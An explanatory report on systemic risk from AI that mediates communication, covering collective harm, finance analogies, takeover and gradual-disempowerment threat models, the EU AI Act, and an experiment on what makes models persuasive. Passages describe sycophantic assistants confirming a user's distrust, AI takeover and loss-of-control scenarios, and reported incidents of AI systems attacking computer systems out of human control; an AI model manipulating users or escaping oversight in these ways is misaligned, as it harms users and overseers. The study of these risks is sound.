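# Systemic risk from AI systems that mediate communication between people

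## How AI systems come between people, and three kinds of harm

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system selects, changes, generates or interprets the messages. Examples range in scale from a phone that suggests a reply to a text message to a social network that selects which of a thousand posts a user sees first. Much of the research on such systems is about their effects on the sender and the reader of a message. Their effects on a society in which hundreds of millions of people write, read and argue through the same few systems are less settled. Systemic risk concerns these wider effects. It is the risk that a whole system, and not only some of its parts, breaks down or suffers serious damage.

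The usual starting point is a 2020 paper by Hancock, Naaman and Levy. *AI-Mediated Communication* defines its subject as communication in which a computational agent works on a person's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's goals. Its examples range from spelling correction and Gmail's suggested replies to tools that did not yet exist, which would send birthday wishes without supervision. The paper classifies tools by how much they change a message, the medium they work in, the goal they pursue, how independently of the sender they act, and whether they serve the sender or the receiver.

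Hancock and colleagues also excluded two cases: talking to a voice assistant such as Siri, because the assistant represents no other person, and the ranking of a news feed. They granted that ranking mediates communication in a broad sense, but they thought a definition that included it would be too wide to guide research. That limit is sensible for a study of interpersonal messages, but it would exclude most of the mediated communication relevant to a study of harm to society. A feed's ranking works for the platform rather than the writer or the reader, yet it determines whose posts people see. The wider definition therefore drops the condition that the system act for one of the people communicating. It covers five roles: ranking posts, rewriting a sender's text, summarising or explaining other people's text, answering questions from sources that people wrote, and facilitating a group.

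### Five roles and their reach

Ranking reaches the most people. On Facebook and Instagram, a recommender system selects and orders the posts each user sees. Meta, which owns both platforms, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That figure is an upper limit on how many people use Meta's ranked feeds, because it also includes users of WhatsApp and Messenger, where people mostly write to one another directly.

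Rewriting changes a message before it is sent. Gmail's Help Me Write drafts an email from a short instruction or polishes one the user has already written, and Google has made it free for all users, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported internal Google data showing that 70% of enterprise users who use the tool in Gmail or Google Docs took its suggestion. That figure gives some indication of how readily people accept the tool's wording once they have asked for it, but how many people use the tool is unclear.

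A system can summarise or explain messages and other content for the person receiving them. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes how Gmail condenses an email thread with dozens of replies into a few key points when someone opens it. The reader may never read what the others wrote. Similarly, Ask YouTube lets viewers ask questions about a video, get its main points and jump to the relevant moment. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that more than 140 million people used it on YouTube's viewing page in June 2026.

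AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results, differ from the Siri case that the 2020 definition left out because they draw on pages that people wrote. The writer of a page therefore reaches the reader through a model's paraphrase. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search, had more than 1 billion, according to Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026). Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, had reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

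Group facilitation still operates on a small scale compared with these. Polis, for example, is an open-source tool for public consultations. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software sorts the voters into clusters so that organisers can see which statements have support in every cluster. Polis runs one consultation at a time and has no permanent audience comparable to that of a feed or a search engine.

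These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because they are the companies' own counts, some daily and some monthly, and a "user" of AI Overviews may have scrolled past a single generated answer in four weeks. But they are enough to establish the order of magnitude. In at least two of the five roles, one company's systems stand between billions of people and what other people have written.

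Some uses of AI leave no mark on the message. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people who had asked a chatbot how to handle a friend, partner or relative and had then written the message themselves. All were aged between 19 and 30, and most were Chinese. Several preferred the chatbot to their friends because friends always took their side. The sample is too small to show how common the habit is, but it does show that inspecting text cannot detect all of AI's influence, since the decision to apologise or stand firm may have come from a model even when the sender wrote every word.

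### One model, many installations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values are fixed by training. An installation is one place where a model or a ranking system is used, such as an app, a company's internal chat tool or a feature on a platform. Google's Gemini models power features in Search, YouTube and Gmail, and each of those features is a separate installation. Outside firms add many more. Pichai said that over 9 million developers build with Google's models each month, and that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use Google's product for businesses. These figures don't show how many installations there are, since one developer may run many and another none, but there are far more installations than models.

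Installations that run the same model share its weights, and so share any tendencies it acquired in training. If a model tends to soften criticism, it will tend to do so in an email tool, a customer-service window and a homework app, unless something in the installation counteracts it. Hancock and colleagues warned early on that Gmail's suggestions could shift the norms of language even among people who do not use them. They cited a study that found suggested replies in text messaging were too positive ("sounds great!").

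System instructions are text that an operator writes to set the model's task, tone and limits, and that the software places before the user's input. Every user of one installation gets the same instructions, but a bank's chat tool and a dating app have separate instructions even if both run on the same weights. A badly worded instruction therefore affects only one installation, however large, while a flaw in the weights can affect every installation that runs on them.

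When a company hosts a model on its own computers and replaces it with a new version, the installations that follow the latest version change together, often without any action by the people who run them. According to Pichai, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash across its own products and its service for developers on the same day it announced the model in May 2026. By contrast, a downloaded copy of a model keeps the weights it came with, so a later update from the company will neither break nor repair it. People have downloaded Google's Gemma models, which are small enough to run on a personal device, more than 900 million times.

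Much else varies from user to user. Gmail's suggested replies draw on a person's past emails to imitate their style, an installation may look up its own documents, some developers train the model further, and the model chooses words partly at random. "Gemini" is also a family of models of several sizes and ages. So two people who use the same model seldom get the same sentence, and researchers have to look for common tendencies in averages over many messages. Similarly, a platform may apply one ranking rule to everybody and still produce a different feed for each user, because each user's history differs.

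### From one friendship to everyone's letters

Individual harm is damage to an identifiable person. Suppose a woman writes a clumsy apology to an old friend, and a writing tool turns it into three smooth sentences. The friend, who knows how she writes, takes the smoothness for indifference and stops answering. Both people are harmed, and either could say what went wrong if they knew about the tool.

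Now suppose the same thing happens a million times and damages a million friendships. The total is aggregate harm, the sum of many individual harms. It may be very large, but it includes no new kind of harm, and repairing every friendship would leave no harm behind.

Collective harm is damage to something people share that is more than the sum of individual harms. In the example, it begins when readers learn that a machine may have written any warm message they receive. Because they can't tell which ones, they start to discount all of them. A man who has never used an AI writing tool sends a friend an apology in his own words, and the friend gives it half the weight it would once have had. Repairing the million friendships would not help him, because people would still trust written apologies less as a sign of what the sender feels. Everyone who writes or reads apologies depended on that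 trust.

Aggregate and collective harm therefore differ in kind, and either can occur without the other. A million friendships could break without readers trusting letters any less. People could also come to give every apology a little less weight, even if hardly any friendships broke.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, with 399 people, that tested part of the last step. Participants read an invented scenario and then a message from one of its characters, with or without a note that AI had helped to write parts of it. In the first study they rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person ($w$) and a cold person ($c$) would be to communicate in that way. The score $w/(w+c)$ measures what the message reveals about the sender. Ratings of 8 and 2 give 0.8, which is strong evidence of warmth, while a score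 of 0.5 means that the message gives no evidence either way. An apology was stronger evidence of warmth without the note than with it, and a message of blame was stronger evidence of coldness. In the second study the note lowered the sender's warmth ratings for thanks and apologies, but the drop disappeared for boasting and blame. So readers treated the message as weaker evidence of character, good or bad, as in the example, rather than simply holding the use of AI against the sender.

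But those readers had a label to go by, and most real messages carry none. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people posts in the style of LinkedIn, the professional network, one written by a person and three altered by a model. They did not mention AI until participants had rated the posts. Alteration had no detectable effect on trust. When participants then had to judge which posts a human had written unaided, they were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance, and when unsure they tended to assume a human author. These results support the first half of the last step, that readers cannot tell, but not the second half, that they therefore discount everything.

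Suspicion seems to be what is missing. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people rated Airbnb hosts as less trustworthy when a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, although humans had written every profile. Suspicion alone was enough to lower trust, and because people are so poor at spotting AI text, they will often suspect the wrong person. However, a larger experiment by Li and Yang in 2024, which put AI labels on both human-written and machine-written content, found no significant effect on credibility, so even the link between suspicion and lower trust is uncertain. The collective harm in the example therefore seems possible, but it has not yet been shown to be a general habit of readers. It would require a wary public, and the participants in the LinkedIn experiment had not grown wary. Their trust was a problem in a different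 way, because the instruction that raised ratings most also told the model to add an idea the author had never had, and readers found the result more trustworthy.

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) draws a closely related distinction for AI in general, between individual, collective and societal harm. Her "collective" harm is the sum of the harms to a group's members, which is aggregate harm in the sense used above. Her "societal" harm is close to what this report calls collective harm. In her leading example, a biased facial recognition system wrongs one person of colour, then many. It also harms the interest that people of every colour have in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, even if the system never scans them. But Smuha counts only wrongful harms, and her societal harm must affect an interest of society at large. Collective harm can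 also affect something that a smaller group shares, such as trust within a single workplace or online forum.

Smuha draws this line because courts mostly wait for an injured person to complain, and that person may never come forward. She gives three reasons, all of which fit the friendship example. The friend does not know that a tool rewrote the apology. Even if she did, one cooled friendship is too small a loss to justify a lawsuit. And the sender agreed to use the tool for her own convenience, but the people who bear the wider harm did not agree to it. Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from the repeated acts of many people, so no single act looks like its cause. Smuha compares it to pollution. EU environmental law lets members of the public challenge certain official decisions without proving a loss of their own, and she proposes similar rights for AI.

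### Where the views part

There are three views on how serious these harms are. The first is that the harm arises in the connected system, where many people rely on the same model and on one another. This view borrows its idea of systemic risk from finance. The second is that systemic risk will come from the most capable models themselves. The third is that the danger is overstated and that AI mediation can help people understand each other. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems push people's messages in the same direction, whether a small push grows or fades as it passes from person to person, and whether it reaches people who never use the system. It is also about what experiments on social media feeds have found about society rather than single users, and what happens when one fault or manipulation reaches every installation at once. A further legal question is whether the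 Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, can address a harm that no individual is able to prove.

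## The view that the harm lies in the connected system

Banks keep only a small part of their depositors' money as cash, often less than 5%. If too many depositors want their money at once, even a bank with good loans can run out of cash and fail. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, explains that the damage then spreads because banks lend to one another and hold deposits with one another. When one bank defaults, a second may be unable to pay a third. At the height of the Great Depression, from 1930 to 1933, about two thousand American banks failed each year.

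People who hold the first view think that communication now has similar connections, through shared models, ranking systems, and the messages people use to decide whom and what to believe. They think these connections could seriously damage a society even if every model in it were unremarkable and each output were tolerable on its own.

### What finance means by systemic risk

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) gives one of the most cited definitions of systemic risk, as the danger that an entire system fails. Kaufman and Scott found that economists used the term for three things. The first is a big shock, such as a collapse in property prices, that hits most banks at once. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss is larger than B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and B then defaults on Bank C. The third, which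 they call a common shock, can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing. When one bank fails, depositors wonder which others made the same bad loans. Finding out takes time, so they withdraw their money from every bank that looks similar, including sound ones.

The common shock is the closest parallel to the case of the man who wrote his apology without AI and got half the credit for it. He was harmed because other people doubted that he had written it himself.

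Schwarcz begins with the chain reaction, quoting Kaufman's earlier definition, in which one event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. He argues that nobody prevents it because systemic risk is a tragedy of the commons, like a shared pasture that each farmer overgrazes. A bank keeps the profit from a risky loan, but much of the danger to the system falls on others, so no bank has enough reason to hold back. The same reasoning applies to a company that offers a writing tool. It gains when people use the tool more, and it bears almost none of the harm if people everywhere come to trust written messages less.

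Schwarcz was writing just after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, while losses on American mortgages were spreading through the financial system. The 2008 crisis destabilised economies around the world and established systemic risk as a concept in European law. A 2010 EU regulation defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy, meaning the businesses and households outside finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, conclude from this history that systemic risk comes more from the interaction between a system's parts than from the properties of any one part. They therefore criticise the EU's AI Act for tying the term to the most advanced models.

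### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, climate research, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them. The first is scale and scope, meaning how much of the system the harm affects. The second is collective harm, and the third is whether the damage may be irreversible. The fourth is complexity, meaning that the parts of the system connect in so many ways that a local failure can spread along paths nobody can fully predict.

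Hacker and colleagues apply these criteria to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. ChatGPT once wrongly linked a Norwegian man to child murder. This seriously harmed him, but they would not call the risk systemic as long as such cases remain exceptional. It becomes systemic when plausible falsehoods are so common that people lose trust in their sources of information, including evidence in court, and no longer share a basic set of facts. Correcting individual errors would not then restore that trust.

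This account clearly explains how individual harm could become collective harm, but the evidence covers only the first step. Hacker and colleagues cite studies of how often models state falsehoods, such as one from 2024 that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both long since replaced. Those studies count errors but don't measure whether anyone's trust fell as a result. The criteria also lack thresholds. Large-scale discrimination and environmental damage, the paper's other two cases, meet every criterion, like hallucinations, so it is hard to say what kind of widespread harm would not.

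The four levels describe where the connection lies. At the level of a single model, the connection is one model or platform that is used almost everywhere. The paper's example is a leading language model whose biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. In communication, one model might polish emails, job applications and letters to newspapers. If it treats one region's blunt style as rude, people from that region will sound less like themselves in all three.

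Several models can also fail in the same way, because their developers trained them on similar data or built them to similar designs. Suppose three search engines, each with its own model, summarise a dispute over a new dam, and all three leave out the farmers' objection. A careful reader who compares the summaries trusts them more because they agree.

When a model works inside a platform, each can magnify the other's faults. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced large numbers of sexualised images of people without their consent, and the platform gave the images an audience. Hacker and colleagues call this a "nearly perfect example" of harm at this level, and it is certainly a case of aggregate harm. They do not test whether it also damaged something shared, for instance by making women in general less willing to post pictures or opinions.

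At the institutional level, a model becomes part of how an organisation with power over people makes decisions. The paper's example is predictive policing, in which software that has absorbed past bias decides where police resources go. In communication, a ministry might use a model to condense 50,000 letters about a bill into two pages. If the model drops unusual arguments, the minister never learns of them, and the law may outlast the model by decades. The ministry is invented, like the dam and the blunt region. These examples explain what the levels mean but don't show how often such failures happen.

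Academic writing on AI uses the term "systemic risk" much more loosely than finance does. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in three databases, and lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. The categories include large-scale influence on communication and information systems, the erosion of democratic processes and lasting changes to human relationships. Among the sources are the difficulty of perceiving harm and the cumulative effects of AI practices. The taxonomy follows the AI Act in treating systemic risks as large-scale threats to society, and notes that in finance the term means the collapse of a system through interconnected failures. It does not judge whether the risks it lists are plausible. It is a useful survey of scholars' concerns, but gives little support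 to the view that the harm lies in the connected system.

### How acceptable outputs can add up

In a second version of the view, the harm builds up over time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read it alone would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, however, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps confirming the same story, until other explanations become hard for the person to consider.

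Li and colleagues call the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect". Safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so it underestimates harm that depends on a history of use. They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see:

- It is less noticeable. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and examine it, but a gradual loss of interest in other people's views leaves no such record.
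- It is hard to attribute. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Both may be true.
- It is hard to measure. A test of single outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score. A study of long use has to settle on an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average over all users can conceal a group that came to harm.

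Li and colleagues' central point follows from logic alone: a sample of acceptable answers cannot establish that months of use are safe. Experiments are needed to show how often long use does go wrong, and the few they cite have mixed results. In one, three weeks with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. In another, four-week experiment, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but since the researchers had not assigned the amount of use at random, heavier use may have been a symptom of people's problems rather than the cause. Li and colleagues treat social media as a guide to what researchers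 should look for rather than as proof that chatbots have the same effects.

Their argument also does not fully support the claim about society. Harm to a million people like the one in their example would be an aggregate harm. It would be a collective harm only if the change in each user affected other people. Li and colleagues do cite research that found such an effect on social media. Users who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later, and they adapted to the norms of their networks, so one person's reaction changed what another person posted. A conversation with an assistant usually has no audience, so any effect on other people would have to come from what users do afterwards, for instance if they treated friends and colleagues with the suspicion that the assistant had confirmed.

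### From slow erosion to catastrophe

Some people who hold this view go much further and argue that erosion of this kind could end in the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until an event it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. She is also an author of both the four-level framework and the taxonomy, so the three works are not fully independent support for the view.

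She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. An AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, and already unstable financial markets crash. After years of deepfakes and disinformation, people distrust one another and the authorities too much to restore order together. Governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Damaged communication is one reason nobody can stop the catastrophe, though it does not start it.

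The scenario is a thought experiment, with no estimate of how likely it is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic only partly supports that reply, because a local outbreak became a global emergency but the world's institutions survived it. She also says that researchers have yet to model these feedback loops and check the models against historical data and experiments.

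Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more general reason why separate harms might make each other worse. The argument has three parts. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. These will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately. And the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. If $H$ stands for the amount of harm, the second claim for two kinds of harm, $a$ and $b$, is that

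$$H(a \text{ and } b) \gg H(a) + H(b).$$

The main reason for expecting this is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Disinformation, for example, leaves some people with false beliefs and makes others distrust reliable sources, so a society struggles to agree on its problems, let alone on what to do about them. Inequality can make this worse by causing unrest and by insulating the most powerful people from the damage. Repeated emergencies can also exhaust institutions, as when the peaks of COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity.

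Of all the steps in these arguments, the claim that bad information can make another emergency worse has the best support from real events. *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility* (Jalli, 2025) describes how false rumours that shelters were checking identity documents spread on social media during Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. The rumours discouraged vulnerable people from seeking safety, and officials had to divert resources to correcting them. But both emergencies were limited in place and time, and the case involves rumours on social media rather than text that a model wrote or changed.

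The last step, from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe, is much less certain. Bales describes three routes: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of most decisions to competing AI systems, and a takeover by power-seeking AI that a weakened society fails to prevent. Bales calls all three speculative and aims only to show that they are plausible enough to deserve study. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as detecting disinformation. Bales also acknowledges that, as of early 2025, disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results.

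Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause systemic harm without a triggering event or a collapse. In their account, economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, who then spend their wages as customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. If AI replaces human work and thought, the systems depend less on people, and people's ability to steer them weakens with it. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to what its citizens want.

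The systems also affect each other, partly through communication. Citizens might try to use politics to protect their economic position, but companies that gain from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. AI may also give states more influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise. Humans could irreversibly lose influence, and possibly go extinct, even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

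The figures for income and spending are accurate for today's economy, and the pressure on companies to adopt cheaper labour is familiar. The claim that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed is an inference. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has ever seen a society in which institutions did not depend on people, so the claim cannot be tested directly against history. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios and points out that both also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence.

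### Does the comparison with finance hold?

One objection is that systemic risk is harder to measure in public debate than in banking. A regulator can add up what one bank owes another. *Deregulating Wall Street*, a paper on American financial regulation, ties a firm's systemic risk to its contribution to the total shortage of capital in the financial system. Nobody can calculate how much a writing tool reduces trust in a society, and public debate has no clear point of failure comparable to insolvency. Without such a measure, critics could call any large change they dislike "systemic". Schwarcz gave a similar warning about finance, saying that systemic risk has an economic definition and should not be used as a political label for every large failure.

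People who hold this view can reply that finance was never as exact as this suggests. Kaufman and Scott cite a simulation, based on American interbank debts in early 1998, in which the largest borrower in one interbank market failed and its creditors lost 40% of what it owed them, far more than creditors normally lose. Only two to six other banks failed, and together they held less than 1% of all bank assets. When creditors lost only 5%, no other banks failed. Kaufman and Scott also found little evidence that failing American banks had ever brought down solvent ones, though Schwarcz cites a later study that attributed between a third and a half of bank failures in the Depression to contagion and cash shortages.

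Five years after Kaufman and Scott published, the financial system was in crisis. The crisis suggests that measurable debts between banks were a poor guide to the danger, though it does not refute their reading of earlier failures, and they had allowed for big shocks and common shocks as well as chains. A risk can also be real before anyone agrees on how to measure it. Even after the crisis, John Taylor, the economist who wrote *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, found the term "systemic risk" as "vague and amorphous" as before, and *Systemic Risks and Macroprudential Bank Regulation* describes regulators who had to act without a consensus on how to define or measure it.

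The reply is stronger still for the common shock, because doubt does not appear on a balance sheet. When investors start to question whether a whole class of banks can absorb its losses, short-term funding dries up even for solvent ones. Talk can speed this up, and Jalli notes that online rumours helped to accelerate the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender. Jalli adds that false information can do systemic damage even if most people do not believe it, because it makes the truth harder for everybody to find out, and because misleading a few officials or journalists may be enough. The commentary does not separate the effect of ranking systems from the effect of what depositors would have told each other anyway.

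Some of the exposure in communication can also be measured. A company knows how many installations run on its model. Jalli proposes that platforms run something like a bank's stress test, in which they would simulate how a false story about an election spreads through a recommender system and show that they could contain it. Such a test would measure how far a falsehood spreads, but not how much damage it does. The comparison with finance is weakest here, because after a banking crisis economists can count the failed banks and lost deposits and use those counts to check who was right.

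*The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System* quotes a definition that international financial bodies proposed in 2009, which describes systemic risk as a disruption to the flow of financial services that could seriously harm the real economy. The equivalent for communication would be a disruption to the flow of reliable information that could have serious effects beyond communication itself, such as families staying away from a hurricane shelter. Researchers can count those effects, even if they cannot measure the health of public debate.

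Kaufman and Scott found that when one bank failed, the share prices of sound banks recovered within a day or two, because investors could find out which banks were in trouble. Readers may not be able to do the same with messages. In Joos and colleagues' experiment with LinkedIn posts, people identified human writing no better than chance, so a general loss of trust in messages might last much longer than a bank run. But readers have much less reason than depositors to join a panic, because a depositor who hesitates may lose her savings, while a reader who goes on trusting her friends' letters usually risks very little.

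## The view that systemic risk comes from the most capable models

People who hold the second view worry more about what a single model can do than about connections. They think the most capable models bring dangers that earlier models did not, and that the best protection is to regulate the few companies that build them. The European Union adopted this view in its 2024 AI Act, which places extra duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many products.

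### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", have a significant impact on the EU's market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the company that trains a model to the companies that build products on it and their customers.

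High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. The word "specific" is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- The kind of danger exists only in the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
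- The danger exists in older models too, but is significantly greater in the most advanced ones. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a model that made an attack much likelier to succeed would qualify.
- The danger comes from something that advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if weaker models do it too.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the law requires a significantly greater danger. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. These guidelines are not binding, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

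This reading has an odd result for communication. If a new model left minority opinions out of its summaries as often as an old one did, the omission would not count as a systemic risk, however many people relied on the summaries, because the new model would add no danger.

The impact on the market can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Harm to public debate would most naturally fall under one of the last two. The condition about the value chain comes closest to the view that the harm lies in the connected system, but it concerns a flaw that passes from a model into products built on it, such as an email tool and a homework app, not a suspicion that passes from one reader to another.

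### How a model falls under the rules

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

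$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than three times the threshold.

The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattacks.

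Companies may follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation directly concerns communication between people.

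The list is a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal attention for violations of fundamental rights, which may already affect many vulnerable people. Providers must still consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when they look for further systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether harms such as discrimination will get much attention in practice. They also write that companies that follow the Code are legally presumed to comply. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only official European technical standards can give that presumption, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

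The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left the definition of systemic risk and the threshold unchanged, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, including additional questions about models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

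### Reasons to start with the strongest models

The best evidence that stronger models add new dangers comes from cybersecurity rather than communication between people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026, because the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems attacked European computer systems in incidents where people lost control of the AI. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent incidents. If only the strongest models can do such things, counting a model's users would not reveal the danger, because one attacker or one runaway system could be enough to cause serious harm.

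A threshold is also easy to apply, because a company can estimate how much computation a training run will take before starting it. Training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros, according to an estimate cited by the European Commission, so the rule was unlikely to affect most small firms.

When a developer hosts its model, a single fix can also reach every installation that runs on it. If a model misleads people in a thousand apps, a regulator can deal with one company instead of a thousand. The 2026 amendments strengthen this approach. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for overseeing AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a Google product that runs on Gemini. The argument is weaker for downloaded models, because later updates don't reach copies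 that people already have.

### What made AI persuasive in a large experiment

For communication, the view depends partly on whether more capable models are also more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards.

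The models changed people's opinions, and the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by 11.76 points on average. In the first experiment, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of its conversations remained.

To find out what made the difference, Hackenburg and colleagues compared model sizes, instructions and kinds of post-training, which is the training that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training run.

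| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 post-training instead of its August 2024 post-training | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, for open models | 2.32 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
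| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Size did matter. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, ten times as much computation added 1.83 points. But among models that their own developers had post-trained, the estimate was only 0.32 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although those models probably took about five and twelve times as much computation to train. Across all the models, the fitted relationship was

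$$\text{added persuasion} \approx 1.59 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the computation used to train the smaller and the larger model. By this formula, a model would need about 160 times as much computation to match the 3.50 points that GPT-4o gained from different post-training.

Personalisation had little effect, and no method added more than one point. This counts against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person. The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with information. Each additional verifiable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

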